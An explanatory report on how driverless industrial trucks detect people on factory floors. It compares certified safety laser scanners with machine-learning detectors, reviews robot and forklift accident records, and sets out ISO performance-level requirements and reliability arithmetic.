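# Machine-learning perception and worker safety where people and driverless vehicles share factory floors

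## Driverless vehicles on factory floors and how they detect people

Driverless industrial trucks bring parts to assembly lines and move pallets between storage and loading docks in factories and warehouses. People walk and drive on the same floors, so each truck needs to detect anyone in its path and stop. It usually does this with a safety laser scanner, a certified sensor that signals a stop when any object enters a set area around the truck. Many trucks also carry cameras, and software trained on example images can now recognise people in what the cameras record. Manufacturers, factories and regulators have not yet settled how far they can rely on that software to stop a truck, or what evidence they would need to do so.

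### The vehicles and the people around them

ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the safety standard numbered ISO 3691-4, defines a driverless truck as a powered truck "designed to operate automatically to transport loads". The standard does not cover vehicles that run on rails or are controlled remotely. The term "driverless truck" includes both automated guided vehicles (AGVs), which follow set routes, and autonomous mobile robots (AMRs), which plan their own paths around obstacles.

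The distinction between automated guided vehicles and autonomous mobile robots (AMRs) is looser on real factory floors. *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* (Brorsson, Ceder and colleagues, 2025) describes six vehicles that carry mufflers to the assembly line in a Volvo truck factory. The paper calls them AMRs, but they never leave their assigned routes, and they slow down or stop when something blocks the way.

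The vehicles also vary in shape. Some are low platforms that carry the load on top. Pallet trucks and driverless forklifts pick up pallets on forks, and forklifts can also lift them onto a rack. Tuggers pull trains of trailers. Some tugger trains cannot reverse, as Brorsson and colleagues point out, so nearby vehicles may have to manoeuvre around them.

The MiR1200, a driverless pallet truck from the Danish maker Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR), carries 1,200 kg at up to 1.5 metres per second, according to MiR (2024). The truck itself weighs 750 kg, according to Konica Minolta's *MiR1200 Pallet Jack*, so fully loaded it weighs nearly two tonnes and can move at about walking pace. Other models are much lighter, such as the two autonomous mobile robots that Omron's *MD Series* catalogue lists at 220 kg each without the battery.

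Most of the people nearby are on foot, such as assemblers, order pickers and supervisors crossing the hall. The ISO standard does not cover the extra hazards of areas open to the public, so it assumes people have had at least some instruction. Maintenance staff also work on the floor, often in positions that a passing pedestrian would not be in. MiR's *General safety precautions* warns that the robot may drive into a ladder or scaffold with someone on it.

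At Volvo, driverless robots make up to 130 deliveries a day, each involving a 150-metre drive among pedestrians and manually driven vehicles. Two months after the field test, researchers interviewed four operators and four truck drivers who worked close to the robots. The operators generally felt safe, though they doubted that the robots would detect a forklift. The truck drivers had the most difficulty, because they found it hard to spot the robots and could not always tell what the robots were about to do. The sample was only eight people at one site, but it suggests that drivers can be at risk from these vehicles, and a hazard to others nearby, even while they stay in their trucks.

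### One trip past a pedestrian

A MiR pallet truck stops when it detects any object inside its protective field, an area around the vehicle. Sensors on the drive motors measure the truck's speed, and the safety system uses the speed and direction to select one of several stored fields before, for example, a worker steps out from between two racks. MiR's *Field switching and Personnel detection* explains that the fields grow as the truck speeds up, are larger when it carries a load, and bend into a turn.

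When the worker's shins enter the field, the laser scanner registers an obstacle wider than about 70 mm and switches off its safety outputs, a pair of electrical signals that stay on only while the field is clear. The vehicle's safety controls then apply the brakes. MiR calls the resulting state a protective stop. Once the field has been clear for two seconds, the vehicle drives on by itself.

According to MiR's *Safety functions overview*, the truck stops inside its protective field if the weight and balance of the load and the grip of the floor are all within specification. On an oily floor, it could therefore fail to stop in time even if its scanner is working perfectly. The fields also don't account for feet, and MiR tells sites to put everyone in the area in safety shoes. When the truck docks at a station, the safety system mutes the protective fields, because otherwise the station would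 trigger a stop. The truck is then limited to 0.3 metres per second, but anyone standing beside it risks being struck.

Personnel detection is a safety function, meaning that its failure immediately raises the risk of injury. Choosing the right protective field is another, since a field too short for the truck's speed would trigger the brakes too late. Under the standard ISO 13849-1, each safety function gets a performance level (PL) for reliability, from a (lowest) to e (highest). MiR rates both functions at PL d.

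### Two systems on one vehicle

The truck navigated that aisle using a system largely separate from the one that detects people. MiR (2020), the user guide for an earlier AMR, covers navigation and control in one chapter and safety in another. The navigation system locates the vehicle, plans a route, and steers around obstacles it detects. The safety system covers collision avoidance, excess speed and emergency stops. If navigation goes wrong, the truck may take a poor route or stop in front of a shadow. Personnel detection is meant to stop the truck before it hits someone, whatever route the planner has chosen.

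The MiR1200's sensors are divided in the same way. MiR (2025) lists three safety laser scanners for detecting personnel, five 3D cameras for detecting pallets and obstacles, and a 3D lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances in many directions) for detecting obstacles. Machine learning is used on the navigation side to find pallets, and RoboticsTomorrow's *MiR1200 Pallet Jack* (2024) reports that the developers trained it on more than 1.2 million real and synthetic images.

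Volvo's system also separates learned perception from emergency braking, though most of its perception happens off the vehicles. Fifteen ceiling cameras send pictures to computers in the factory, where a learned model maps each patch of floor as free or occupied for the planning software. Each robot carries its own short-range radar and a contact bumper, which trigger emergency braking.

In practice, the two systems are less clearly separated. MiR states that the laser scanners are the only safety-rated sensors on its trucks and that they cover a single plane. At any other height, only the 3D cameras and proximity sensors can detect an obstacle, so detecting a person whose body is in the truck's path only above that plane depends on sensors that are not safety-rated. Users can also mark "forbidden zones" on the map to keep the truck out, but these zones are part of the navigation system,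 and MiR tells customers not to rely on them for safety. If the truck's estimate of its own position is wrong, it can drive into one.

### How a safety laser scanner works

A safety laser scanner measures distance with light. It sends out short infrared pulses and times how long each reflection takes to return. The distance is

d = c × Δt / 2,

where c is the speed of light, Δt is the time between sending and receiving, and the division by two allows for the trip out and back. As an illustrative calculation, a leg 4 metres away returns the pulse after about 27 billionths of a second. A rotating mirror sweeps the pulses around, so that the scanner builds up a flat, fan-shaped picture of its surroundings. The model in SICK's *Operating instructions microScan3 Safety laser scanner* (2016) covers up to 275 degrees, with protective fields reaching 4 or 5.5 metres depending on the version.

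The scanner then compares each measured point with the boundary of the protective field. If an object of at least the set width lies inside, the safety outputs switch off. SICK considers a width of 70 mm sufficient on vehicles because the scanner will then detect a leg. The scan plane must be no more than 200 mm above the floor so that the scanner also detects someone lying down; a height of 150 mm suits many vehicles. Many installations add a larger warning field, which has no safety rating but can switch on a light or a horn before anyone gets close enough to trigger a stop.

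This process detects objects without recognizing any of them as people. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the current standard for these devices (IEC 61496-3), covers finding an object's position but leaves out "complex classification or differentiation of the object detected". For a flat-plane scanner, it represents a person as a cylinder of a given diameter, with a minimum surface reflectivity based on people's clothing. The cylinder is a crude model of a person, but an engineer can put it anywhere in the field and check that the scanner's outputs switch off. The scanner can also check itself by measuring a fixed reference object on every sweep and shutting down if the reading drifts.

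The scanner does not detect transparent objects, and mirror-like surfaces may reflect its light elsewhere. Because every distance measurement has some error, DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, says users must add the safety margins given by the manufacturer. The scanner also cannot detect anything above or below the plane it scans. MiR lists overhangs, low pallets and the forks of parked forklifts among the things its robots cannot reliably detect. Any object the scanner does detect stops the truck, whether it is a shin or a cardboard box on the floor.

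### How a learned detector works, and why makers want one

A learned detector takes in an image as a grid of numbers. A neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with many adjustable values, turns the grid into a list of boxes, each with a score for how strongly its contents resemble a person. Developers collect images and have annotators draw boxes around the people in them, rather than writing rules for what a person looks like. A training procedure then adjusts the network's values until its boxes match the drawn ones as closely as possible.

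An engineer then picks a threshold, and any box that scores above it counts as a person. If a real person scores below it, that is a missed detection, or false negative. A false alarm is a report of a person where there is none. Lowering the threshold reduces missed detections but increases false alarms, and no setting is certain to eliminate both.

Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (2026), point to a paradox in using machine learning to detect people. Machine learning is most useful where nobody can write an exact specification, and nobody can write one for "human", so the training images have to serve as the specification. If they contain few crouching people, a detector with no broken parts may still overlook a mechanic kneeling beside a conveyor. Safety engineers call this kind of dangerous shortcoming a functional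 insufficiency, and diagnostics that look for broken parts will not find it.

Part of the appeal of learned detection is a view above and below the scanner's plane. MiR's *Efficient Automation, Collaborative Innovation* advertises 3D detection of obstacles up to the full height of the robot, including the forks of manual trucks. But certified 3D sensors now on sale can provide that view without software that recognises people, so it is no longer much of an argument for learned detection. The IEC standard also covers devices that measure distances throughout a volume and react to anything in it. Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* describes a SICK camera certified to PL c, and New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety* reports PL d certification for an ultrasonic sensor in June 2026.

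Learned detection can tell people from things, which a sensor that only measures distance cannot do. Kurzidem and colleagues developed their detector for a robot arm that must stop when a worker comes near but should carry on when an AGV passes. On a truck, the same ability would allow full speed past a stack of pallets and a stop only for people. At each needless stop, a MiR truck waits at least two seconds and loses more time braking and picking up speed again, and in a cluttered aisle these delays add up. Vendors already sell this capability for forklifts. Robotics 24/7's *ELOKON launches ELOshieldAI dual-layered forklift safety system* reports ELOKON's claim that its AI cameras distinguish pedestrians from vehicles and stationary obstacles and so reduce false alarms. Forkliftaction's *Jungheinrich to offer Arcure AI solution* reports that Jungheinrich offers learned pedestrian detection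 as an option. A vendor's promise of fewer false alarms, however, is not evidence of how many people the system misses.

A driverless truck that keeps going because its software has labelled a shape "pallet" saves a few seconds if the label is right. If the shape is actually a person, the truck is driving at them. A scanner cannot make this mistake because it doesn't label what it detects. How far a learned detector may override or replace a scanner is therefore a separate design decision.

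### Maker, integrator and site operator

Three parties share responsibility for the result. The maker designs the vehicle and states the limits within which it is safe. The integrator combines vehicles, software and site equipment into one system. The site operator runs the system, trains the staff and keeps the floor in the condition the other two assumed.

The safety of a driverless truck depends partly on how it is installed and used. MiR's *Product presentation* calls the MiR1200 "partly completed machinery", which someone must integrate and commission before use. ISO's standard has an annex on preparing the areas where the trucks run. In the United States, Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports that the trade association A3 completed its series on industrial mobile robots in 2026 with ANSI/A3 R15.08-3, which covers the user's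 duties.

One company can hold more than one of these roles, sometimes unintentionally. SICK warns that an operator who changes how a scanner is mounted or wired needs a new risk assessment and may have to take on the manufacturer's obligations. With a learned detector, an operator could affect the system's safety without touching the vehicle, for instance by changing the lighting or issuing new workwear. The hall may then look different from the training images the maker chose, and only the operator knows what it looks like now.

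## Listing the hazards: how workers are hurt in mixed traffic

Anyone making a driverless truck safe, or judging whether it is, needs a list of the ways it could hurt people. Engineers can write much of that list at a desk by going through the truck's tasks and asking what might go wrong in each. Accident reports add events that few people would think of. At a bottling plant in Washington State in 2015, for example, a torn strip of plastic wrap set off the events that killed a worker.

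### What the accident records cover

Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the Severe Injury Reports that US employers send to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. Mobile robots caused 23 of these accidents, which led to 27 injuries, mostly leg and foot fractures. The other 54 accidents involved stationary robots and led to 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso.

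Each report includes a short account of what happened. Sanders and colleagues sorted these accounts by the worker's task, what triggered the accident and what contributed to it. They started with predefined categories and added themes that emerged from the text. A site could use the same method on its own accidents and near misses. They conclude, among other things, that collision-avoidance systems need to detect individual limbs. This matters for driverless trucks because some protective fields, such as MiR's, make no allowance for feet. But a low vehicle will mostly hit legs and feet whatever the reason it failed to stop, so the fractures alone don't show that a sensor missed anything.

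According to OSHA's *2024 Annual Report of work-related severe injuries and illnesses*, employers must report an injury only if it leads to inpatient hospitalisation, an amputation or the loss of an eye. They need not report a toe broken under an AGV if the worker goes home the same day. OSHA's dataset of these reports excludes deaths. It also excludes most employers in states that run their own safety programmes, so it covers only about half of US workers. The Washington death is missing for both reasons. OSHA also warns that employers may underreport, and it does not publish how many robots were running or for how long. The 23 accidents therefore show how workers can be hurt, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens.

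Even the accidents that employers do report are hard to find. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues (2019), in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, pointed out that robot injuries had no standard classification code. The website RecallCheck reproduces four OSHA reports about AGVs, which code two of the vehicles as handling machinery and two as industrial vehicles, all "not elsewhere classified". Researchers therefore have to search the written accounts for words such as "robot", and some accounts give little detail. The whole account of a 2015 accident in Louisiana, also on RecallCheck, is that an AGV struck an employee, who went to hospital with a fractured left leg. It doesn't give the cause, which could have been a blind corner, a muted sensor or a wet floor.

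Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, ran a keyword search on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' census of fatal injuries and found 41 robot-related deaths, seven of them involving mobile robots. Layne thinks the search probably missed some, and "AMR" was not among the keywords. At least 24 of the 41 people died during maintenance on the robot, 12 of them while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault. Most of the robots were stationary, so the proportion of deaths during maintenance may be different for driverless trucks.

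Insurance claims cover less serious injuries. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims, of which 64 involved mobile robots. About 85% of all the claims were for medical care only, with at most a week off work. One employee working on an AGV reached underneath it for a safety switch, and the wheel ran over his hand.

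### Three accidents, step by step

The Washington plant used driverless forklifts to move pallets of bottled water. When a truck's sensors detected an object or worker in its path, the truck stopped and sounded an alarm until a worker removed the obstacle. CDC's *Fatality Narrative* explains that long strips of plastic wrap often tore off the pallets and stuck to the forks. If a strip hung in the detection field, the truck treated it as an obstacle, which employees said happened frequently.

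The manufacturer's manual told workers to press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle. After an emergency stop, someone had to reset the truck by hand. Without an emergency stop, the truck resumed work as soon as the obstacle was gone.

On 9 December 2015 an alarm sounded, and a 45-year-old dock coordinator with about a year at the plant went to deal with it. Investigators believe that he bent or knelt under the raised forks, outside the sensors' field, and pulled out the plastic without pressing the emergency stop. With the field clear, the system reset and the forks came down, crushing him against the truck's wheel cover. A colleague found him slumped over the truck and pressed the emergency stop after it started moving again. He died in hospital.

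The sensors on that truck apparently worked. They detected the plastic, stopped the truck, and then correctly found that the field was empty. The man was outside the area they covered, and the truck's software lowered the forks because the field was empty. State rules prohibited employers from letting anyone stand under raised forks, and the truck carried warning signs. The investigators recommended written procedures, training and spot checks, in findings that eLCOSH's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* labels preliminary. Those measures rely on people following a rule every time, during a chore that frequent alarms had made routine. A truck that always waited for a deliberate reset near its raised forks would have been safer even when someone forgot the rule.

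The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV* summarises an OSHA case from 24 May 2019. An employee was putting labels on pallets beside an AGV. The vehicle's software had excluded the area where she was working, but someone had changed the area's status to "free". The AGV brought a pallet of tile into the area and pinned her between it and another pallet. A co-worker tried to use the emergency stop at the back of the vehicle, but it failed. The employee went to hospital with a dislocated and fractured hip.

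The AGV's map allowed the delivery because the software change had removed the exclusion. A sensor covering the space where the pallet was going could still have stopped the vehicle, but OSHA doesn't state in its summary whether the vehicle had one. Even if it did, the AGV may have muted its protective fields to set the pallet down, as MiR's trucks do when docking. The employee's other protection was the emergency stop, which did not work.

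In the third case, from 12 June 2021, an employee was working on one AGV when a second one approached and struck him with its forks. He went to hospital with a broken leg, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg*. The two-sentence account leaves out whether the second vehicle had a sensor facing its direction of travel and whether anyone had closed the route. Either measure could have prevented the injury. Making the first AGV safe to work on would not have been enough, because the danger came from the traffic around it.

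### Hazard classes and what better perception would change

An analyst can turn accidents like these into a hazard list by asking whether each truck would still have hurt the person if its sensors had located everyone nearby perfectly. If not, better perception is a possible remedy; otherwise, the remedy lies in the floor layout, the truck's programming or the way people work.

Blind corners and crossings belong on the list even though none of the driverless accidents above clearly involved one. OSHA's *Employee's foot amputated after forklift collision* describes a 1993 accident with manual trucks, in which a man driving a stand-on truck backwards turned a corner, ran into another truck's clamp and lost his foot. No sensor mounted on a vehicle can detect someone behind a solid wall, with or without machine learning. Fixed cameras such as the ones on Volvo's ceiling could help, if they cover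 the junction and the truck acts on what they detect. Otherwise the truck has to approach slowly enough to stop once the person comes into view, or the site has to open up the corner or keep people away from it.

Loads and forks can hit people at a height that the truck's scanner does not cover. In Texas in 2021, according to RecallCheck, a pole carried by an AGV struck an employee in the chest. A scanner 150 or 200 mm above the floor might not prevent such an injury, because a long pole can reach someone before their legs enter the protective field. Better perception has the most to offer for this hazard, although a 3D sensor that reacts to any object would be enough. The safety system also needs the load's dimensions, or it will protect the space around the truck but not around the pole.

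Racking, walls and parked vehicles make a collision worse because the person has nowhere to go. *Fate's Often our Cruelest Teacher* (2012), in the trade magazine MH&L, reported that a worker at a Kraft warehouse in Granite City, Illinois, had died between a laser-guided AGV and a metal rack. The worker's job included overseeing the site's AGVs, so familiarity with the vehicles was not enough protection. An OSHA spokesman told the magazine "We have not had this type of event before", but OSHA had already cited sites in North Carolina and New York over hazards from automated vehicles. Better perception can prevent trapping if it stops the truck while there is still a gap, but whether there is a gap depends on how close to the racking the planners ran the route.

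A truck that restarted while someone was clearing or repairing it killed the man in Washington, and one that moved during similar work injured the man in Ohio. Both men were touching the truck or under part of it, outside the view of sensors aimed at the path ahead. A maker could add sensors under the forks, but it would still have to cover every position a mechanic might be in. Cutting the power and locking it off works wherever the mechanic is. The main cause is therefore procedure, along with software that restarts trucks too readily. MiR's trucks also restart automatically, which is suitable when a worker has walked past but dangerous when the worker has crawled out of view.

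Better perception could still have helped earlier in the Washington accident. The man went under the forks because the truck had stopped for a piece of plastic. If a detector had recognised the plastic as harmless, the truck might have continued, and he would have had no reason to approach. This is probably the best safety argument for learned detection from these accidents, because false alarms lead people to approach machines. The danger is that the detector could also miss a hand holding the plastic, and the truck would keep moving towards a person.

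Changes to zones or maps can turn a safe workplace into a delivery point overnight, as they did in 2019. The fault lay in how someone made the change. Nobody seems to have checked who was using the floor space before freeing it, which is a change-control problem. A dependable sensor would be a good backup, but even a perfect detector would have left the AGV attempting pallet deliveries to a workstation.

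Conflicts between vehicles often hurt someone who is not in the moving vehicle's path. In Illinois in 2018, an employee was standing between two cars of an AGV train, adjusting a crate, when a colleague drove up alongside in another AGV. Cargo on the second AGV caused a collision, and the employee fractured a lower leg. According to RecallCheck, OSHA coded the accident as a pedestrian struck by a vehicle that another vehicle had pushed. Manual forklifts cause similar injuries. OSHA's annual report describes an employee who had left his forklift to pick a product when a colleague's truck bumped the forklift and pushed him into the pallets, breaking his ribs.

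When a person is hidden behind another vehicle, a detector that looks only for people may find nobody to stop for, while a scanner would stop for the vehicle. A learned detector that let the truck treat vehicles as less urgent than people could therefore make this hazard worse. Drivers who step off their trucks are also easy to overlook when listing hazards. In Georgia in 2017, a temporary worker got down from a manual clamp truck and was pinned between it and an AGV, according to RecallCheck. Perfect detection would probably have helped him if the AGV was still moving when he got down, though the account gives no distances. Separate lanes or a set place to dismount would have helped regardless of what the AGV detected.

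Detecting people helps least with the hazard of falling loads. Plant Services' *Worker's legs crushed and then amputated after warehouse forklift accident* (2024) describes a British accident in which a manual forklift was carrying two stacked pallets of slate tiles that were not secured to each other. The accident happened as the driver turned, and a 64-year-old man picking orders nearby lost both legs. If a driverless truck carried the same load, stopping for a person would not keep the tiles in place, and a hard stop could shift them. The load needs to be secure before the truck sets off, and a camera could help check that it is.

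A list built from past accidents will still be incomplete for a truck that relies on a learned detector. None of these accounts establishes that the software missed a person who was in clear view of a camera. Most do not mention sensors at all, and an accident described only as someone "struck by an AGV" could have involved such a failure. Engineers have to add missed detections to the list from what they know about the technology, without waiting for someone to be injured.

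### Comparing driverless trucks with manual forklifts

Manual forklifts hurt far more people. The National Safety Council, a US safety organisation, reports from federal data that forklifts were the source of 84 deaths at work in 2024. That is about one in 60 of the 5,070 deaths in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026). Forklifts also caused 25,110 injuries and illnesses in 2023–2024 that led to days off, restricted work or a job transfer. The forklift figures include order pickers and powered platform trucks.

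*2025 National Forklift Safety Day Statistics* (2025), from MHEDA, a trade association of equipment distributors, lists 67 forklift deaths for the year before. The rise from 67 to 84 could easily be chance. Both figures use the injury codes the Bureau adopted in 2023, so comparisons with earlier years are less reliable.

OSHA's severe injury data allow a closer comparison, because the mobile robot accidents come from the same source. OSHA counted 5,186 severe forklift injuries from 2015 to 2024, or about 519 a year. The 27 mobile robot injuries from 2015 to 2022 come to about 3.4 a year. Forklifts caused roughly 154 times as many severe injuries annually, but this ratio alone is not strong evidence for driverless trucks, because there are also many more forklifts.

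The figure that matters is a rate:

injury rate = number of injuries ÷ hours of operation.

If all the forklifts in OSHA's data together ran for 154 hours for every hour of mobile robot use, the two rates would be equal. If they ran for 1,000 hours, the robots' rate would be about six times the forklifts' rate, and if they ran for 50, it would be about a third. None of these sources gives the hours, so the counts are compatible with either machine being more dangerous. The robot count is also probably too low, because it includes only reports that describe the machine recognisably.

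Safety claims often cite injury counts without hours of exposure. The trade magazine ISHN cited the 41 deaths and 77 accidents and called the dangers of self-operating equipment minimal compared with other workplace hazards, but small totals are expected when machines are uncommon, as these were for most of the period. The news site HR Dive reported a more careful statement by the National Safety Council that robots, especially AMRs, may be able to reduce injuries. Robot-related claims in Ohio dropped by 51% over the two decades, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that safety standards may have contributed. However, we can't calculate how much the risk per robot changed without knowing how many robots Ohio had each year.

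Driverless trucks will probably be safer than manual forklifts in some respects. Forklift injury figures include drivers, such as the man who lost his foot in 1993, and driverless trucks remove that risk. A working scanner can also detect people behind the truck when a driver might forget to look. OSHA's report describes a woman who had just picked up a pallet and started walking when a reversing forklift knocked her down and ran over her foot. A driverless truck with a protective field covering its direction of travel should have stopped for her. But the restart and software accidents have no close equivalent on a manual truck, whose driver would probably have noticed someone under the forks or in the way of the pallet.

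A fair comparison of driverless trucks and manual forklifts would cover similar work in similar halls. Driverless trucks may get the long, predictable routes while manual forklifts unload trailers in crowded docks, so a lower injury rate could reflect the job more than the vehicle. Injuries per kilometre would be more informative for collisions, because a truck that spends half its shift waiting for a load adds hours without much risk. Injuries per hour would be better for accidents at a standstill, such as forks coming down on someone. It would also help to report injuries to pedestrians separately from injuries to drivers, since removing the driver does not by itself protect people on foot.

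Serious injuries are rare enough that a good record at one site proves little. As an illustrative calculation, assume that manual trucks cause one severe injury per million operating hours. If driverless trucks were exactly as dangerous, the chance of seeing no injuries in N hours would be

P = e^(−N / 1,000,000).

That chance falls to 5% only after about 3 million hours. A fleet of 100 trucks, each running 5,000 hours a year, would need six years without a severe injury before its operator could say with 95% confidence that the fleet's severe injury rate was below the assumed manual rate. A maker with several thousand trucks in service could collect as many hours within months if its customers reported both their injuries and operating hours.

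## Setting how reliable the detection of people must be

After listing the hazards, an engineer has to decide how reliable the protection against each one must be. For a truck that could run into someone, the engineer chooses a performance level from a to e, each of which corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. Machinery standards give a method for choosing the level and set a minimum for driverless trucks.

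### From a hazard to a performance level

ISO 12100 covers risk assessment for all kinds of machines. The engineer first defines the machine's limits, including what it carries, where it runs, who is nearby and how people might foreseeably misuse it. For each hazard, the engineer then estimates how bad the injury could be and how likely it is, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the engineer should first try to design the hazard out, then add safeguards, and only then turn to warnings and instructions, such as the signs and manual at the Washington bottling plant. Where a truck route crosses a walkway, the engineer should therefore try moving the route before choosing a sensor.

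When a safeguard depends on a control system, ISO 13849-1 converts the risk into a required performance level. Its risk graph is a decision tree with three questions:

- Is the likely injury slight, or is it irreversible or fatal?
- Are people exposed to the hazard rarely and briefly, or often or for long periods?
- Can someone usually get out of the way, or hardly ever?

If any injury would be minor, exposure is infrequent and people can avoid the hazard, the required level is a. Frequent exposure raises the level by one, and so does a hazard that people can hardly avoid. The risk of serious injury raises it by two.

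As an illustrative calculation, take a fully loaded MiR1200 crossing a walkway. It weighs 1,950 kg and moves at 1.5 metres per second, so its kinetic energy is

E = ½ × 1,950 × 1.5² ≈ 2,200 joules,

about the energy of a 75 kg person who has fallen three metres. The injury could easily be serious. If people meet the truck there every ten minutes, exposure is frequent, since the guidance in ISO 13849-1 draws the line at once every 15 minutes. On an open floor, a pedestrian can see the truck coming at walking pace and step back, which makes the required level d. If racking hides the truck until it is a metre away, or leaves the pedestrian nowhere to go, the result is e.

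Two competent engineers could easily disagree about that last answer, and their disagreement would change the allowed failure rate tenfold. ISO 3691-4, the driverless truck standard, limits this discretion by requiring at least level d for detecting people. ISO gives the truck standard precedence over general machinery standards where their requirements differ, so a maker can't use the risk graph to argue for level c.

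A site may still need more than the minimum. Cristal Standards' *Automated Warehouse with Robots Transporting Boxes* (2026), by a consultant at the testing company Intertek, warns against treating the truck standard, ISO 3691-4, as a complete solution. The standard requires an ISO 12100 assessment for hazards it does not cover, and the consultant lists traffic density, slopes, awkward loads and interactions between vehicles among the likely sources of these hazards. A steep or slippery floor, for example, could justify a higher level for braking or speed monitoring. A higher level makes the brake controls less likely to fail but doesn't make the truck stop any sooner, so the site would also need a lower speed or a longer protective field. At the blind crossing, opening up the corner could bring the required level back from e to d, and it would help pedestrians even when the sensor is working.

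### What the failure rates mean

The table gives the dangerous failure rate for each level. To illustrate, the last column converts this rate into the average time between dangerous failures for one truck that runs 5,000 hours a year.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average years between failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 2 to 20 |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 20 to 67 |
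| c | 1 in a million to 3 in a million | 67 to 200 |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 200 to 2,000 |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 2,000 to 20,000 |

At the weakest rate that still counts as level d, personnel detection would fail dangerously about once every two hundred years on each truck. A fleet of 100 such trucks would run half a million hours a year and have one of these failures about every two years. Most of them would not injure anyone, because a person also has to be in the truck's path before someone notices the fault.

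The rate applies to the whole safety function, from the sensor through the controls to the signal that applies the brakes. If a dangerous failure of any part disables the function, the rates add up:

total rate = sensor rate + controller rate + brake control rate.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three parts has a rate of 4 in 10 million per hour. Each part qualifies for level d by itself, but their combined rate is 1.2 in a million per hour, which meets only level c. Cristal Standards lists over-reliance on certified subsystems among the common weaknesses in AGV safety cases, and the way these rates add up is one reason it is a weakness. Certified parts can also fail to work together, for instance if a controller selects the wrong protective field for a scanner that is working correctly.

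### Redundancy and diagnostics

Level d usually takes two channels, meaning two separate paths that can each trigger the stop. ISO 13849-1 rates a channel by its mean time to dangerous failure, and in most designs an engineer may claim no more than 100 years. As an illustrative calculation, one channel with the full 100 years and no self-checks has a dangerous failure rate of

1 ÷ (100 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 1.1 in a million per hour,

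just too high for level d. With two independent channels, both have to fail before the truck loses its protection. Each has about an 18% chance of failing within 20 years, so the chance that both do is about 3.3%. Spread over those 20 years, that is roughly 1.9 in 10 million per hour, well within level d, even if nobody ever repairs the channel that fails first.

Diagnostics reduce the rate further. If the truck detects the first fault and stops, it usually does so before the second channel fails too. ISO 13849-1 rates diagnostics by diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures they detect. The standard classes coverage below 60% as none and coverage of 99% or more as high.

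The arithmetic for two channels assumes that they fail independently, but a voltage surge or water in a shared housing could disable both at once. If a tenth of the failures in the example disabled both channels, they would add 1.1 in 10 million per hour and raise the rate by more than half. ISO 13849-1 therefore includes a checklist of measures against common-cause failures, such as separate wiring, different technologies and protection against heat and interference. A design must score at least 65 out of 100 points on this checklist.

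The standard sorts designs into five categories by how they behave when a fault occurs. In categories B and 1, a single fault can disable the function, though category 1 uses better components to make faults rarer. Category 2 adds regular self-tests. In category 3, no single fault disables the function, and in category 4, a build-up of undetected faults doesn't disable it either. Designers can reach level d with category 2 or 3, while level e normally takes category 4.

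Some makers instead use safety integrity levels from IEC 62061, which *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes as a parallel framework. Safety integrity level 2 covers the same failure rates as performance level d. The paper also notes that the emergency stop standard, ISO 13850, classes an emergency stop as a complementary measure. An emergency stop works only if somebody sees the danger and reaches the button, so even a very reliable one can't make up for weak detection of people.

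### What ISO 3691-4 requires of driverless trucks

ISO 3691-4 sets a minimum level for each safety function. *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), from the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, counts 27 safety functions in the 2020 edition. Personnel detection and braking control need level d, and parking brake control needs level b. *Safety on Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), from Pilz, a maker of safety controls, also lists level d for the emergency stop, c for overspeed detection and b for load handling. Pilz cautions that load handling may often need more than b, depending on the load's mass and movement. ISO mentions no change to these levels in its summary of what was new in the 2023 edition.

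The 2020 edition sets no required level for steering, which TÜV Rheinland considers a limitation. The choice of protective field depends on the truck's direction, so a steering fault could take the truck outside the area its scanner is checking.

The older European standard, EN 1525, required only that the detection system generate a signal enabling the brakes to stop the truck. ISO 3691-4 requires the truck to stop before its rigid parts or load touch the person. TÜV Rheinland notes that an assessor must therefore examine the brakes and the sensor together. The brakes must also apply automatically if the power fails.

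This requirement protects people who are standing still, but in the 2020 wording that *A Digital Twin Approach for Adaptive Compliance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) quotes, it does not cover anyone who steps in front of the truck or walks towards it. A worker who walks out from between two racks in front of a truck may therefore be hit even though the truck meets the standard and has no faults. Level d describes how often the detection fails and gives no assurance about people who appear too late for the truck to stop.

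To verify personnel detection, testers use cylinders in place of people. One is 70 mm in diameter and 400 mm tall and stands upright in the path, like a lower leg. Another, 200 mm in diameter and 600 mm long, lies across the path like a person on the floor. A truck with a contactless sensor has to stop before it touches either one. An annex to the standard matches each requirement with a way of checking it, such as an inspection, a measurement or a functional test. Cristal Standards reports that many makers provide too little evidence that the complete vehicle works in its real surroundings.

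The required protection also depends on where the truck runs. ISO defines four kinds of zone:

- An operating zone is any defined area in which the truck works.
- An operating hazard zone is a part of it where people can be exposed to a hazard, for instance because clearances are tight or trucks are transferring loads.
- A restricted zone is enclosed to keep out unauthorised people.
- A confined zone is enclosed to keep out everyone.

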